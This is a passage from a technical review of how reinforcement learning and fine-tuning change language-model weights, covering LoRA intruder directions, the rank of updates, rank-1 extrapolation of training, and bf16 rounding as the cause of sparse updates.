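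LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in LLaMA2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none among their ten strongest directions, even with thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. Full training mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. LoRA behaved like full training at very high rank, and a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics at rank 2,048 had no intruders. Code was a partial exception, because full training and LoRA had similar numbers of intruders when Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the ten strongest directions. They attribute this to the large difference between code and ordinary text.

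The number of intruders doesn't measure the rank of a change. Increasing every weight by 1% is normally a full-rank change, but it creates no intruders because the singular directions stay the same. A rank-1 change that only strengthens an existing direction also creates none. The number also depends on the training procedure. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and training only B with a well-conditioned A frozen produced far fewer.

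The difference affects how much the model forgets. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting by the increase in loss on text like the pretraining data. In RoBERTa runs on MNLI, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but no significant correlation with test accuracy. To find out whether the intruders caused the forgetting, they weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse.

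The intruders still contribute to accuracy on the task, especially in the smallest adapters. In the rank-1 model trained on MNLI, cutting them to 10% of their strength reduced accuracy by 18.7%. LoRA forgot less than full training in most single-task runs, but it forgot more with a high learning rate or when the model learned six tasks in sequence. All these experiments were supervised, so they don't show how common intruders are after RL.

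### Why exact rank says little

Mukherjee and colleagues directly measured the rank of the changes that RL makes to weight matrices. They averaged the rank over each model's matrices and reported the average as a share of the maximum possible rank.

| Model | Training method | Mean rank of the delta |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B | DPO | 99.8% |
| Eurus 7B | PRIME | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 99.4% |
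| Llama-3 8B | KTO, a preference method | 99.2% |

These figures don't necessarily contradict the LoRA hypothesis, because a little noise is enough to give a matrix full rank. Training adds plenty of noise through random choice of problems, random sampling of answers and rounding of stored weights. An update with only one important direction can therefore have nearly full rank, just like an update that uses all directions equally.

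Even computing the rank requires a judgement, because rounding errors keep singular values from being exactly zero. Software therefore counts only the singular values above a cut-off. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns in 32-bit arithmetic, a common default cut-off is about 0.05% of the largest singular value, so a direction one two-thousandth as strong as the leading one can still add one to the rank.

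Effective rank reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For full fine-tuning of RoBERTa on MNLI, Shuttleworth and colleagues found an entropy effective rank above 400, out of a maximum of 768. A value that high is compatible with a single dominant direction. The entropy measure uses the singular values without squaring them, so hundreds of weak directions add up to a large total. For example, a 768×768 delta with 90% of its energy in one direction and the other 10% in random noise would have a stable rank of about 1.1 but an entropy effective rank of about 425. Altaf's case for a noise baseline therefore applies here.

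Effective rank also depends on the training settings. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained LoRA adapters of rank 768, which could represent a change of any rank. The effective rank was above 100 when the scaling factor γ was 2, and below 50 when γ was about 0.01. Both adapters learned the same task, so the task alone doesn't determine the effective rank.

### The rank needed to keep performance

A more direct test is to remove most of a finished delta and see how well the model still works. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, did this with eight models, covering five RL algorithms as well as SFT and distillation. For each weight matrix, they kept only the largest singular component of the delta, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. They scaled this rank-1 matrix up to the norm of the full delta and added it to the base weights.

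After RL, the rank-1 versions performed about as well as the fully trained models on mathematics, and some did slightly better. Models trained with SFT or distillation needed more directions. Their deltas were 10 to 100 times larger than the RL deltas, with a smaller share of the norm in the leading direction. The rank-1 result for RL is compatible with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because an update can contain many directions that the benchmark score doesn't depend on.

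The exact size of the rank-1 change wasn't critical, though accuracy was highest when its norm was about 0.7 times that of the full delta. When Cai and colleagues added other strong directions one at a time, several also improved reasoning substantially. So the leading direction is enough to get most of the improvement, but other directions carry some of it too.

Cai and colleagues say the rank-1 model recovers over 99% of the performance gains, but the measure they define is its accuracy divided by that of the fully trained model. Like the 90% standard for intrinsic dimension, this ratio can overstate the share of the gain. Their Qwen3-8B model already had 91% of its final accuracy on GSM8K after 10% of its GRPO training. A ratio of 99% is still a strong result.

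### Rank over time

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* also reports a rank-1 finding, but about a different matrix. In it, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the weights keep moving in the same direction during RL. If they do, one could train for a short time, extend the path and skip the remaining steps. Their method, RELEX, does the following for each weight matrix:

1. Save the weights after every training step in an initial window, and subtract the starting weights from each saved copy.
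2. Flatten each delta into one long row of numbers, and stack the rows in order of time.
3. Find the leading singular direction of this stack, v₁. It has one entry for every weight in the original matrix.
4. Measure how far each delta extends along v₁. This gives one number per step, cₜ.
5. Fit a straight line, cₜ ≈ at + b, to these numbers.
6. Predict the weights at a later step T as W₀ + (aT + b)v₁, with v₁ folded back into the shape of the matrix.

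The stack has one row per training step, so its rank describes how the update changes over time. We can call this the trajectory rank, as opposed to the matrix rank of a single delta. Two paths for a 4×4 matrix, each with four checkpoints (t = 1 to 4), show that the two ranks are independent.

| Delta at checkpoint t | Matrix rank of each delta | Trajectory rank |
|---|---|---|
| t × 0.001 × identity | 4 | 1 |
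| 0.001 in the t-th diagonal position, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 4 |

In the first path, the update grows without changing its pattern, so every flattened row is a multiple of the same row. In the second, each delta is as simple as possible but points in a new direction.

A trajectory rank of 1 therefore doesn't mean that a small adapter could hold the update, since v₁ has as many entries as the weight matrix. If one saves only the final delta, the trajectory rank is 1 whatever the delta's matrix rank.

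Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models with GRPO on MATH for 500 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. They then used RELEX to predict the checkpoint at step 500 from the first 75 or 100 steps.

| Model | Untrained | Full RL | RELEX | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 75 (15%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 75 (15%) |
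| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% | 100 (20%) |

RELEX's average score across MATH and five other mathematics benchmarks was 1.6 points higher than full RL's for the smallest model, 0.7 points higher for the middle one and 0.9 points lower for the largest.

These results are somewhat optimistic, because Wei and colleagues tried windows of 50, 75, 100 and 125 steps and, for each model's main result, used the one that gave the best MATH accuracy at step 500. A longer window didn't always help. For the 4-billion-weight model, accuracy was 85.6% with a 75-step window and 83.7% with a 125-step window. Much of the gain also comes early. For the smallest model, the checkpoint that RELEX predicted for step 100, only 25 steps beyond the window, scored 67.8%, which represents 84% of the improvement from full training.

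Predictions further ahead were less reliable. With a window of 125 steps, the smallest model still scored 71.6% at a predicted step 1,000. With a window of 50 steps, the largest model fell to 22.7% at the same predicted step, far below its untrained score. Wei and colleagues conclude that the right window depends on the model and has to be found by testing.

### A comparison with random motion

Wei and colleagues report that cₜ follows a straight line closely, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average. Random motion would produce much of the same pattern, so the high R² is weaker evidence of a simple path than it seems.

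If each training step moved the weights the same distance in a random direction, the steps would be almost perpendicular to one another, because there are millions of weights. But each delta is the sum of all steps so far, so neighbouring deltas would share most of their steps. A stack of such deltas therefore has a strong leading direction. In theory, this direction holds about 81% of the energy, and its coefficient fits a straight line with an R² of about 0.96.

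One can also calculate what RELEX would predict for such a random walk. Wei and colleagues extrapolated from the first 75 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and measured how well their predictions matched the real deltas. The table compares their average results with the theoretical values for a random walk.

| Comparison of predicted and real delta | Measured | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity at step 100 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
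| Cosine similarity at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted length ÷ real length at step 100 | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Predicted length ÷ real length at step 500 | 2.70 | 2.47 |

The agreement means that a strong leading direction and a nearly straight line aren't enough to show that RL follows a simple path. It doesn't prove that the weights move at random, and the measured values are averages over many matrices in one model. By step 500, the prediction is far from the real weights. It points in a substantially different direction and is almost three times too long.

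The accuracy results are better evidence. A random direction wouldn't raise a model's MATH score by more than 20 points, so v₁ must include a useful part. Training may combine a small, steady drift that improves the answers with a larger random movement that has little effect on them. RELEX would then extend both, which could explain why a large error in the weights does little harm to accuracy, and why accuracy collapses if the extrapolation goes too far.

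Wei and colleagues propose a related explanation, that projecting onto v₁ removes noise. In a test on the smallest model, RELEX gave 71.6% at step 500, and extrapolating the raw weights gave 70.7%. Using five directions instead of one gave 70.6%, and using ten gave 70.5%. These differences are consistent with the explanation, but they are small.

### Whether the path is straight

AlphaRL, an RL acceleration method from Cai and colleagues, also uses rank-1 updates to skip training steps. However, it decomposes the weight change at each checkpoint separately, so the leading direction can change from one checkpoint to the next. Its rank is therefore a matrix rank rather than a trajectory rank.

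AlphaRL also fits its line between the rank-1 update and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, rather than between the update and the training step. It then solves for the update that corresponds to the fully trained model's accuracy. As Cai and colleagues define the measure, this requires knowing or guessing the final accuracy in advance. They report an average R² of 0.914, but a good fit is easy to get here because the update vector has thousands of entries and there are relatively few checkpoints.

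The table gives their average scores for Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks, using three on-policy RL algorithms.

| Algorithm | After 40% of training | With AlphaRL added | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 |
| GRPO | 45.3 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| RLOO | 46.4 | 48.5 | 50.8 |

AlphaRL closed nearly all the remaining gap for DAPO, two thirds of it for GRPO and about half for RLOO.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, challenge the idea that these updates change linearly. They fitted a linear regression to the rank-1 part of the delta at each of the first ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. In four models, R² was below zero for more than half of the parameter updates, which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate. For some updates, R² was below −0.5.

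The R² of 0.98 in RELEX doesn't contradict this, because the two tests measure different things. Wei and colleagues fit a line to steps they have already observed, along one fixed direction chosen to account for as much of the path as possible. Chen and colleagues predict checkpoints that the regression hasn't seen, and they allow the rank-1 direction to change between checkpoints. A random walk would do well on the first test and badly on the second, because its past looks fairly straight along the leading direction but its next steps are unpredictable.

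The training runs also differ. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps for 150 steps. If they used the same spacing for the linearity test, that test covered only the early part of training. Wei and colleagues found that early updates match the main direction less well. Even with v₁ computed from all 500 steps, the average cosine similarity was 0.50 at step 100 and rose to 0.91 near step 400.

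Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the straight line with a small neural network. Their method, NExt, trains a rank-64 LoRA for 150 steps and extracts the rank-1 parts of the weight changes. The network learns to predict the change over the next 50 steps. NExt multiplies this prediction by 1.5, adds it to the weights and continues with 100 steps of ordinary RL. Chen and colleagues chose LoRA partly because the leading direction accounted for a larger share of the total singular values than in full training. Some of that difference arises because at most 64 directions share the total in this LoRA, compared with thousands in a full delta.

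After 250 steps, NExt averaged 24.2% on five mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 24.0% for full-parameter RL after 400 steps. The results for three other model sizes were similar. In the same experiments, AlphaRL, also with 250 steps, scored lower than full-parameter RL on three of the four models.

NExt's better results may not come from its curved prediction, because NExt also trains with LoRA and returns to ordinary RL after the jump. When Wei and colleagues replaced the line in RELEX with a neural network, accuracy at step 500 rose only from 71.6% to 72.1%, and accuracy at step 200 fell slightly. A straight line can therefore predict the weights poorly and still produce a model that scores well.

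## How many weights change

Rank describes the pattern of a delta across a whole matrix. A simpler measure is the number of individual weights that differ after training. Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models whose developers had left every weight free to change and hadn't used any technique to encourage sparse updates. Most weights were still unchanged in each of the ten models in the main comparison.

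### Counts from released models

The table gives their counts at their usual tolerance of 0.00001. ORPO and SimPO are preference methods like KTO, and PRIME rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers.

| Model | Training method | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 76.9% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% |
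| Llama-3 8B | KTO | 81.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | SimPO | 86.5% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% |

Their appendix also lists a second ORPO model, with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged.

SFT changed far more weights than RL did. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged in three of the same models (both sizes of Tulu 3, and Eurus-2). In the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3, SFT left 6.8% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% for the DPO stage that followed.

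In the DPO and PRIME models, nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between the other layers and hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 7-billion-weight models. It also found that RL rarely changes the input embeddings or the output layer, whereas SFT changes the output layer substantially.

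RL doesn't always change fewer weights than SFT, though. Wu and colleagues applied the same tolerance to 13 models. Five of the six SFT models had at most 22% of their weights unchanged, while six of the seven RL models had at least 70% unchanged. The exceptions were the SFT model MiniMath, with 60.4% unchanged, and one RL model, with 46.5%.

### What counts as unchanged

Zhu and colleagues argue that a fixed tolerance is the wrong test for bf16 weights, because the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight smaller than 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002) can move to the next representable value and still count as unchanged, because the gap is at most 2⁻¹⁷ (about 0.0000076). Very small weights can change by much more proportionally. In the paper's example, a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 without exceeding the tolerance. Above 2⁻⁹, the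 gap is at least 0.000015, so the test detects every change.

When both checkpoints are in bf16, the tolerance can hide real changes and make an update look sparser than it is, but it can't make the update look denser. Two weights with identical bits differ by exactly zero, so they are never counted as changed.

The size of the error varies a lot between models. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their counts with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact comparison.

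| Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B (PRIME) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |

The choice hardly matters for DeepSeek Math, but it raises the share of changed weights from 19% to 48% for Math-Shepherd. Eurus 7B's update goes from the sparsest in the main comparison to an ordinary one.

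Zhu and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if its bf16 values before and after training are within 0.1% of each other. Neighbouring bf16 values always differ by more than 0.39%, so only identical values pass. By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The table shows some of their results.

| Starting model | Training | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
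| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO | Mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | Mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | GRPO | Mathematics and code | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | Mathematics | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO (DeepCoder) | Code | 45.5% |

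The two Qwen3-14B models give the fairest comparison between SFT and RL because both started from the same base model and were trained on mathematics. SFT and RL still differ under the stricter test, but the claim that RL leaves at least two thirds of the weights unchanged no longer holds.

### A disagreement about DeepScaleR

DeepScaleR is a good test of how much the choice of tolerance affects the reported share of unchanged weights, because three groups have measured it. Zhu and colleagues found that 53.8% of its weights were unchanged, while Wu and colleagues, using the fixed tolerance, found 77.4%. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also used the fixed tolerance, compared both checkpoints in bf16, and found 77.9%.

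The difference is in the expected direction but surprisingly large. If the tolerance were the only cause, about 24% of the model's weights would have changed by less than 0.00001. In bf16, only weights smaller than about 0.002 can change by so little. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, including a Qwen2.5 model of the same size as DeepScaleR, the median weight size was at least 0.0098. If DeepScaleR's weights follow a bell curve and their median size is at least that large, no more than about 11% of them are below 0.002. So unless DeepScaleR has unusually many tiny weights, the tolerance explains less than half of the difference.

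The rest is unexplained, but the groups may have prepared the files differently. The 0.1% test matches an exact comparison only if both sets of weights are in bf16. If one set had been in 32-bit form, the test would also have counted changes that rounding to bf16 would remove. This is only a guess, because Zhu and colleagues define their test for weights stored in bf16.

*PRISM* (2026) uses a different test, counting a weight as changed only if it moves by at least 1%. A single step between neighbouring bf16 values is at most 0.78% of the weight, so this test ignores all one-step changes. By this measure, RL changed about 5% of the weights. The share was nearly the same in the attention, MLP and Mamba layers of a hybrid model (Mamba is an alternative to attention). Mid-training, a large-scale stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, changed more than 90% of the attention and MLP weights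 in Granite-3.3.

### The data and the algorithm

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning text the model is already likely to produce. They argue that a model needs little change to learn from such text. In-distribution data includes answers the model writes itself, as in on-policy RL, and fixed data similar to what the model has already seen in SFT. To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, they compared SFT and DPO on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

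| Model | Training | In-distribution data? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated in rounds (RAFT++) | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after SFT | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO without earlier SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | DPO | No | 7.7% |

In the first row, the model wrote several answers to each problem, and SFT used only the correct ones (rejection sampling). Both SFT and DPO produced sparse updates on in-distribution data and dense updates on other data, so the difference in sparsity can't be due to the algorithm alone.

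They also tested the KL penalty, which is commonly used in RL to keep the model's output probabilities close to those of the starting model. It made almost no difference to how many weights changed, though it might be expected to reduce the number. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

These comparisons support the data explanation but don't isolate the effect of the data, because the models, datasets and amounts of training all differ. Even the two runs on Qwen's own answers differ by 22 points. One of the ORPO models is hard to reconcile with the explanation. Its developers applied ORPO directly to the pretrained Mistral 7B, using fixed preference pairs and no earlier SFT stage. This setup resembles the dense DPO run on Llama, yet 76.9% of the weights were unchanged.

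Yu and colleagues also tested whether RL updates are sparse because rewards carry little information. They used on-policy distillation, where a teacher gives feedback on every token of the model's own answers. With DeepScaleR as the teacher, 83.0% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's weights were unchanged, compared with 26.6% after SFT on fixed data. An update can therefore be sparse even when the feedback is detailed.

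The most direct test of the data explanation does not support it. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into 1-billion-weight students, varying only whether the teacher or the student wrote the training answers. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's answers left at least as many weights unchanged as training on the student's own. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more. With a tolerance of 0.000001, 85.3% to 89.6% of the weights were unchanged at a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 51.9% to 60.0% at 0.00005.

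The data could still have an effect in ordinary SFT. The teachers and students came from the same model family, so the teachers' answers may have been closer to the students' own output than human-written text or another family's output would be. But unlike Mukherjee and colleagues, Piskorz and colleagues controlled the learning rate, so the contrast between sparse and dense updates in public models may be due in large part to the learning rates that developers choose.

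### Longer training

More training changes more weights, but the increase slows. Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 checkpoints from one PRIME run with the starting model. The share of unchanged weights fell quickly at first, then levelled off at around 80%.

On average, about 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. Mukherjee and colleagues found that about 72% never changed at any checkpoint. About 20% differed from their original values at the end, and the other 8% changed during training but returned to their original values. The same weights must have changed repeatedly, because if each interval had changed a fresh random 7%, less than a quarter of the weights would have been untouched after 20 intervals.

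This is also why Miahi and Belilovsky's figure for single steps, about 99%, is so much higher than the counts for whole runs. Over eight steps, more than 98% of the bf16 weights were still unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that during RL on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 1% of the bf16 weights changed at each update, even though almost all of the trainer's 32-bit weights did.

It isn't clear that every run levels off near 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had 86.0% of its weights unchanged after more than 8,000 steps, over 20 times as many steps as PRIME. But R1-Zero is also a much larger model, and they found that within the same family, larger models tend to have sparser updates.

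Long runs on small models have changed many more weights. ProRL trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Under Zhu and colleagues' exact test, only 38.4% of the model's weights were unchanged, and only 36.3% were unchanged in a second version. Three other RL models from the same starting point, each trained only on mathematics or code, had 45.5% to 53.8% of their weights unchanged. Both the longer training and the broader mixture of tasks could have contributed to the difference.

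Yu and colleagues report that JustRL, another RL model from this starting point, had only 34.7% of its weights unchanged, even by the fixed tolerance. By the same test, 77.9% of DeepScaleR's weights were unchanged. JustRL's delta was also about seven times larger than DeepScaleR's, relative to the starting weights.

Wu and colleagues tracked sparsity during PPO training of models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights. The number of changed weights grew throughout training, but accuracy went up and down, so the extra changes didn't reliably make the models better.

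### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated training with the same data and settings but froze the weights that hadn't changed in the full run. To do this, they multiplied each gradient by a mask with a 1 for each weight that had changed and a 0 for each weight that hadn't. They ran this experiment with DPO on the 8-billion-weight Tulu 3 and with PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

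| Method | Test | Full training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Average of five reasoning and knowledge tests | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| PRIME | MATH-500 | 69.8% | 72.2% |

The differences are too small to show that freezing weights helps. On MATH-500, 2.4 points is 12 more correct answers out of 500.

Mukherjee and colleagues also claim that the two runs produce nearly the same model, because 94.0% of the weights matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. However, most of these matches are automatic, because the mask excludes weights that full training hardly moved, and masked training leaves those weights at their starting values. If the DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, like the released Tulu model, then about two thirds of the trained weights matched. If the PRIME run was as sparse as the released Eurus-2 model, the share is about 59%.

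The complete match within 0.0001 is even less informative, because few weights are likely to move that far. In the released Tulu model, 81.4% of the weights moved by 0.00001 or less. Both experiments used a learning rate of 0.0000005. With Adam, the usual optimiser, a typical step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so a weight would have to move in one direction for about 200 steps to travel 0.0001. Two runs could move a weight by 0.00005 in opposite directions and still count as matching. The untrained model might also match nearly all the final weights at this tolerance, but that comparison is missing.

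The test scores are therefore better evidence than the matching weights. But they don't show whether the particular weights in the mask matter, because Mukherjee and colleagues didn't try a random mask of the same size. Yu and colleagues added this control when they repeated the experiment with on-policy distillation. The table gives the highest accuracy that each run reached.

| Weights trained | Competition mathematics (language model) | Geometry (vision-language model) |
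|---|---|---|
| All | 35.5% | 55.7% |
| Those that changed in the full run | 35.1% | 54.2% |
| A random set of the same size | 32.9% | 52.3% |

The chosen weights did better than random ones in both settings, so the choice of weights matters. But the advantage was only about two points, and a random set came within 3.5 points of full training. Masked training therefore works in large part because a model can learn well with most of its weights frozen, whichever weights those are.

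Masked training could save computation only if a cheaper run gave a good enough mask, and the masks from different runs overlap only partly.

### Agents and newer models

The early counts came mostly from models trained to chat or solve math problems. More recently, developers have used RL to train agents, which use tools or carry out tasks over many steps. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted the changed weights in several such agents in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, using the fixed tolerance of 0.00001.

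| Starting model | Trained for | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coding | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tool use | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Memory over long texts | 54.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Tool use | 56.8% |

The first three agents started from the same model, but training changed 17 times as many weights in the memory agent as in the coding agent. It also changed more weights in the tool-use and memory agents than in any model in Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison. An exact test could find more changed weights in these agents, but not fewer.

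Agent training doesn't always change this many weights. Yu and colleagues found that 81.4% of the weights were unchanged in TCOD-B2F, an agent trained by on-policy distillation from the same Qwen model to do household tasks in a text-based simulation. Different groups trained these agents with their own settings, so the counts don't show whether the type of task, the learning rate or the length of training caused the difference.

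Yu and colleagues also measured MiniCPM5-1B, a 2026 model whose developers used on-policy distillation to combine the abilities of several specialised models. That stage left 81.7% of the weights unchanged, which is typical of the earlier results. The choice of optimiser may change such figures in future. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports that GRPO changed more of the weights in two Qwen3 models with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW, the usual variant of Adam.

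There are no comparable counts for the leading closed models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish those models' weights from before or after RL. The largest model in any of these whole-run counts is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025.

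## Rounding and learning rates as causes of sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues explain sparse updates by proposing that most weights receive no training signal. About 72% of weights were the same in every PRIME checkpoint, and they describe these weights as untouched throughout training. They inferred this from the saved bf16 weights and didn't measure the gradients, the values used to calculate which way to move each weight.

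Miahi and Belilovsky measured the gradients in RL runs with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. The changes were therefore lost somewhere between the gradient and the bf16 value. Their explanation is that the changes were so small that rounding removed them.

### From a gradient to a bf16 weight

When a training program keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, each step works as follows:

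1. The program runs the model with bf16 weights and computes a gradient for each weight.
2. The optimiser, usually Adam, turns the gradients into small changes and adds them to the master copy.
3. The program rounds the master copy to bf16 for the next step.

Absorption happens when step 2 changes a master weight but step 3 rounds it to the same bf16 value as before.

The size of the change in step 2 depends mainly on the learning rate. Adam changes each weight by a step of η × m/√v, where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares (omitting a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). If every gradient becomes ten times larger, m and √v both grow tenfold and the step stays the same. The step equals the learning rate when the gradient is steady, and is smaller when the gradient keeps changing sign, because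 the gradients partly cancel in m. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that a step can't exceed 10 times the learning rate with Adam's default settings, or about 1.4 times with the settings common for language models.

Near 0.02, bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so master weights within about 0.00006 of a bf16 value round to it. If training starts from a bf16 checkpoint, each master weight begins exactly on a bf16 value. At their learning rate of 0.000003, one step moves a weight near 0.02 about a twentieth of the way to the rounding boundary, so its bf16 value stays the same. After about 20 steps in the same direction, the master weight crosses the boundary and the bf16 value jumps by about 0.00012.

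Some programs train directly in bf16, without a higher-precision master copy of the weights. Any step too small to change the rounded weight is then lost permanently. If every step is that small, the weight would never move, however many steps pointed the same way.

The way Adam sets its step size also weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' argument that in-distribution data produces sparse updates because it requires little change. If such data only made the gradients smaller, Adam would take steps of the same size, so to make updates sparse, the data would have to affect how consistently the gradients point in one direction. The same reasoning may explain why gradient clipping, which scales down large gradients, had little effect on sparsity in their experiments.

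### Measurements of single steps

Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They ran GRPO on MATH for 400 steps with four random seeds, and compared the bf16 weights before and after each step. The 99% average held for every model, and the share of unchanged weights stayed above 98% even in the steps that changed the most weights.

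The sizes of the weights predict most of this sparsity. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step can move a weight from the middle of its rounding interval to the next bf16 value only if the weight is smaller than about 0.0008. In the five models, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights were larger than that. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the rest of the sparsity to gradients that change sign and to small weights near the middle of their interval.

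It isn't entirely clear how the main runs stored their weights. The main text describes a 32-bit master copy, but an appendix describes the runs as pure bf16 training. This matters because small changes can add up only in a master copy. A separate run on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model did keep a master copy, and more than 99.4% of its bf16 weights were unchanged at each step.

When Miahi and Belilovsky varied the learning rate, higher rates changed more weights, as the rounding explanation predicts. Training became unstable above about 0.000005, so in this setup the learning rates that worked for RL also produced sparse steps. The start of each run also supports the rounding explanation. As the learning rate rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then recovered to between 99% and 99.5%, although the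 learning rate stayed the same. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages, which temporarily make the steps larger while the learning rate is rising.

They also tested whether the steps were sparse because the models trained on their own fresh answers. In one experiment, the model generated new answers only every 32 steps, so it sometimes trained on answers from a version of itself up to 31 steps old. At each step, more than 98.5% of the weights still did not change. This is a mild test, since answers that old are still close to what the current model would write.

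*SparseRL-Sync* tests the effect of rounding more directly by comparing the same kind of update in several number formats. During GRPO training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it measures the update at each synchronisation, when the trainer sends new weights to the machines that generate answers.

| Number format | Bits for the fraction | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
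| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3, depending on the version | 0.07% |

FP16 and bf16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for the fraction, so its values are closer together and fewer changes are lost to rounding. The bf16 figure was similar, at 0.60% to 0.70%, with two other RL algorithms, with asynchronous training and with agent training. In models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights, at least 98% of the bf16 weights were unchanged from the first synchronisation onwards.

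The changes were also spread widely across the model, with only 5% to 6% of the matrices and other weight arrays unchanged at a given synchronisation.

### Training with more precision or larger steps

If rounding causes the sparsity, storing the weights more precisely should remove it. Zhu and colleagues report that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in *RL's Razor* (2025) that most of the sparsity vanished with 32-bit weights, but the model didn't perform any better. This suggests that RL doesn't depend on sparse updates to work, and that losing small changes to rounding does little harm.

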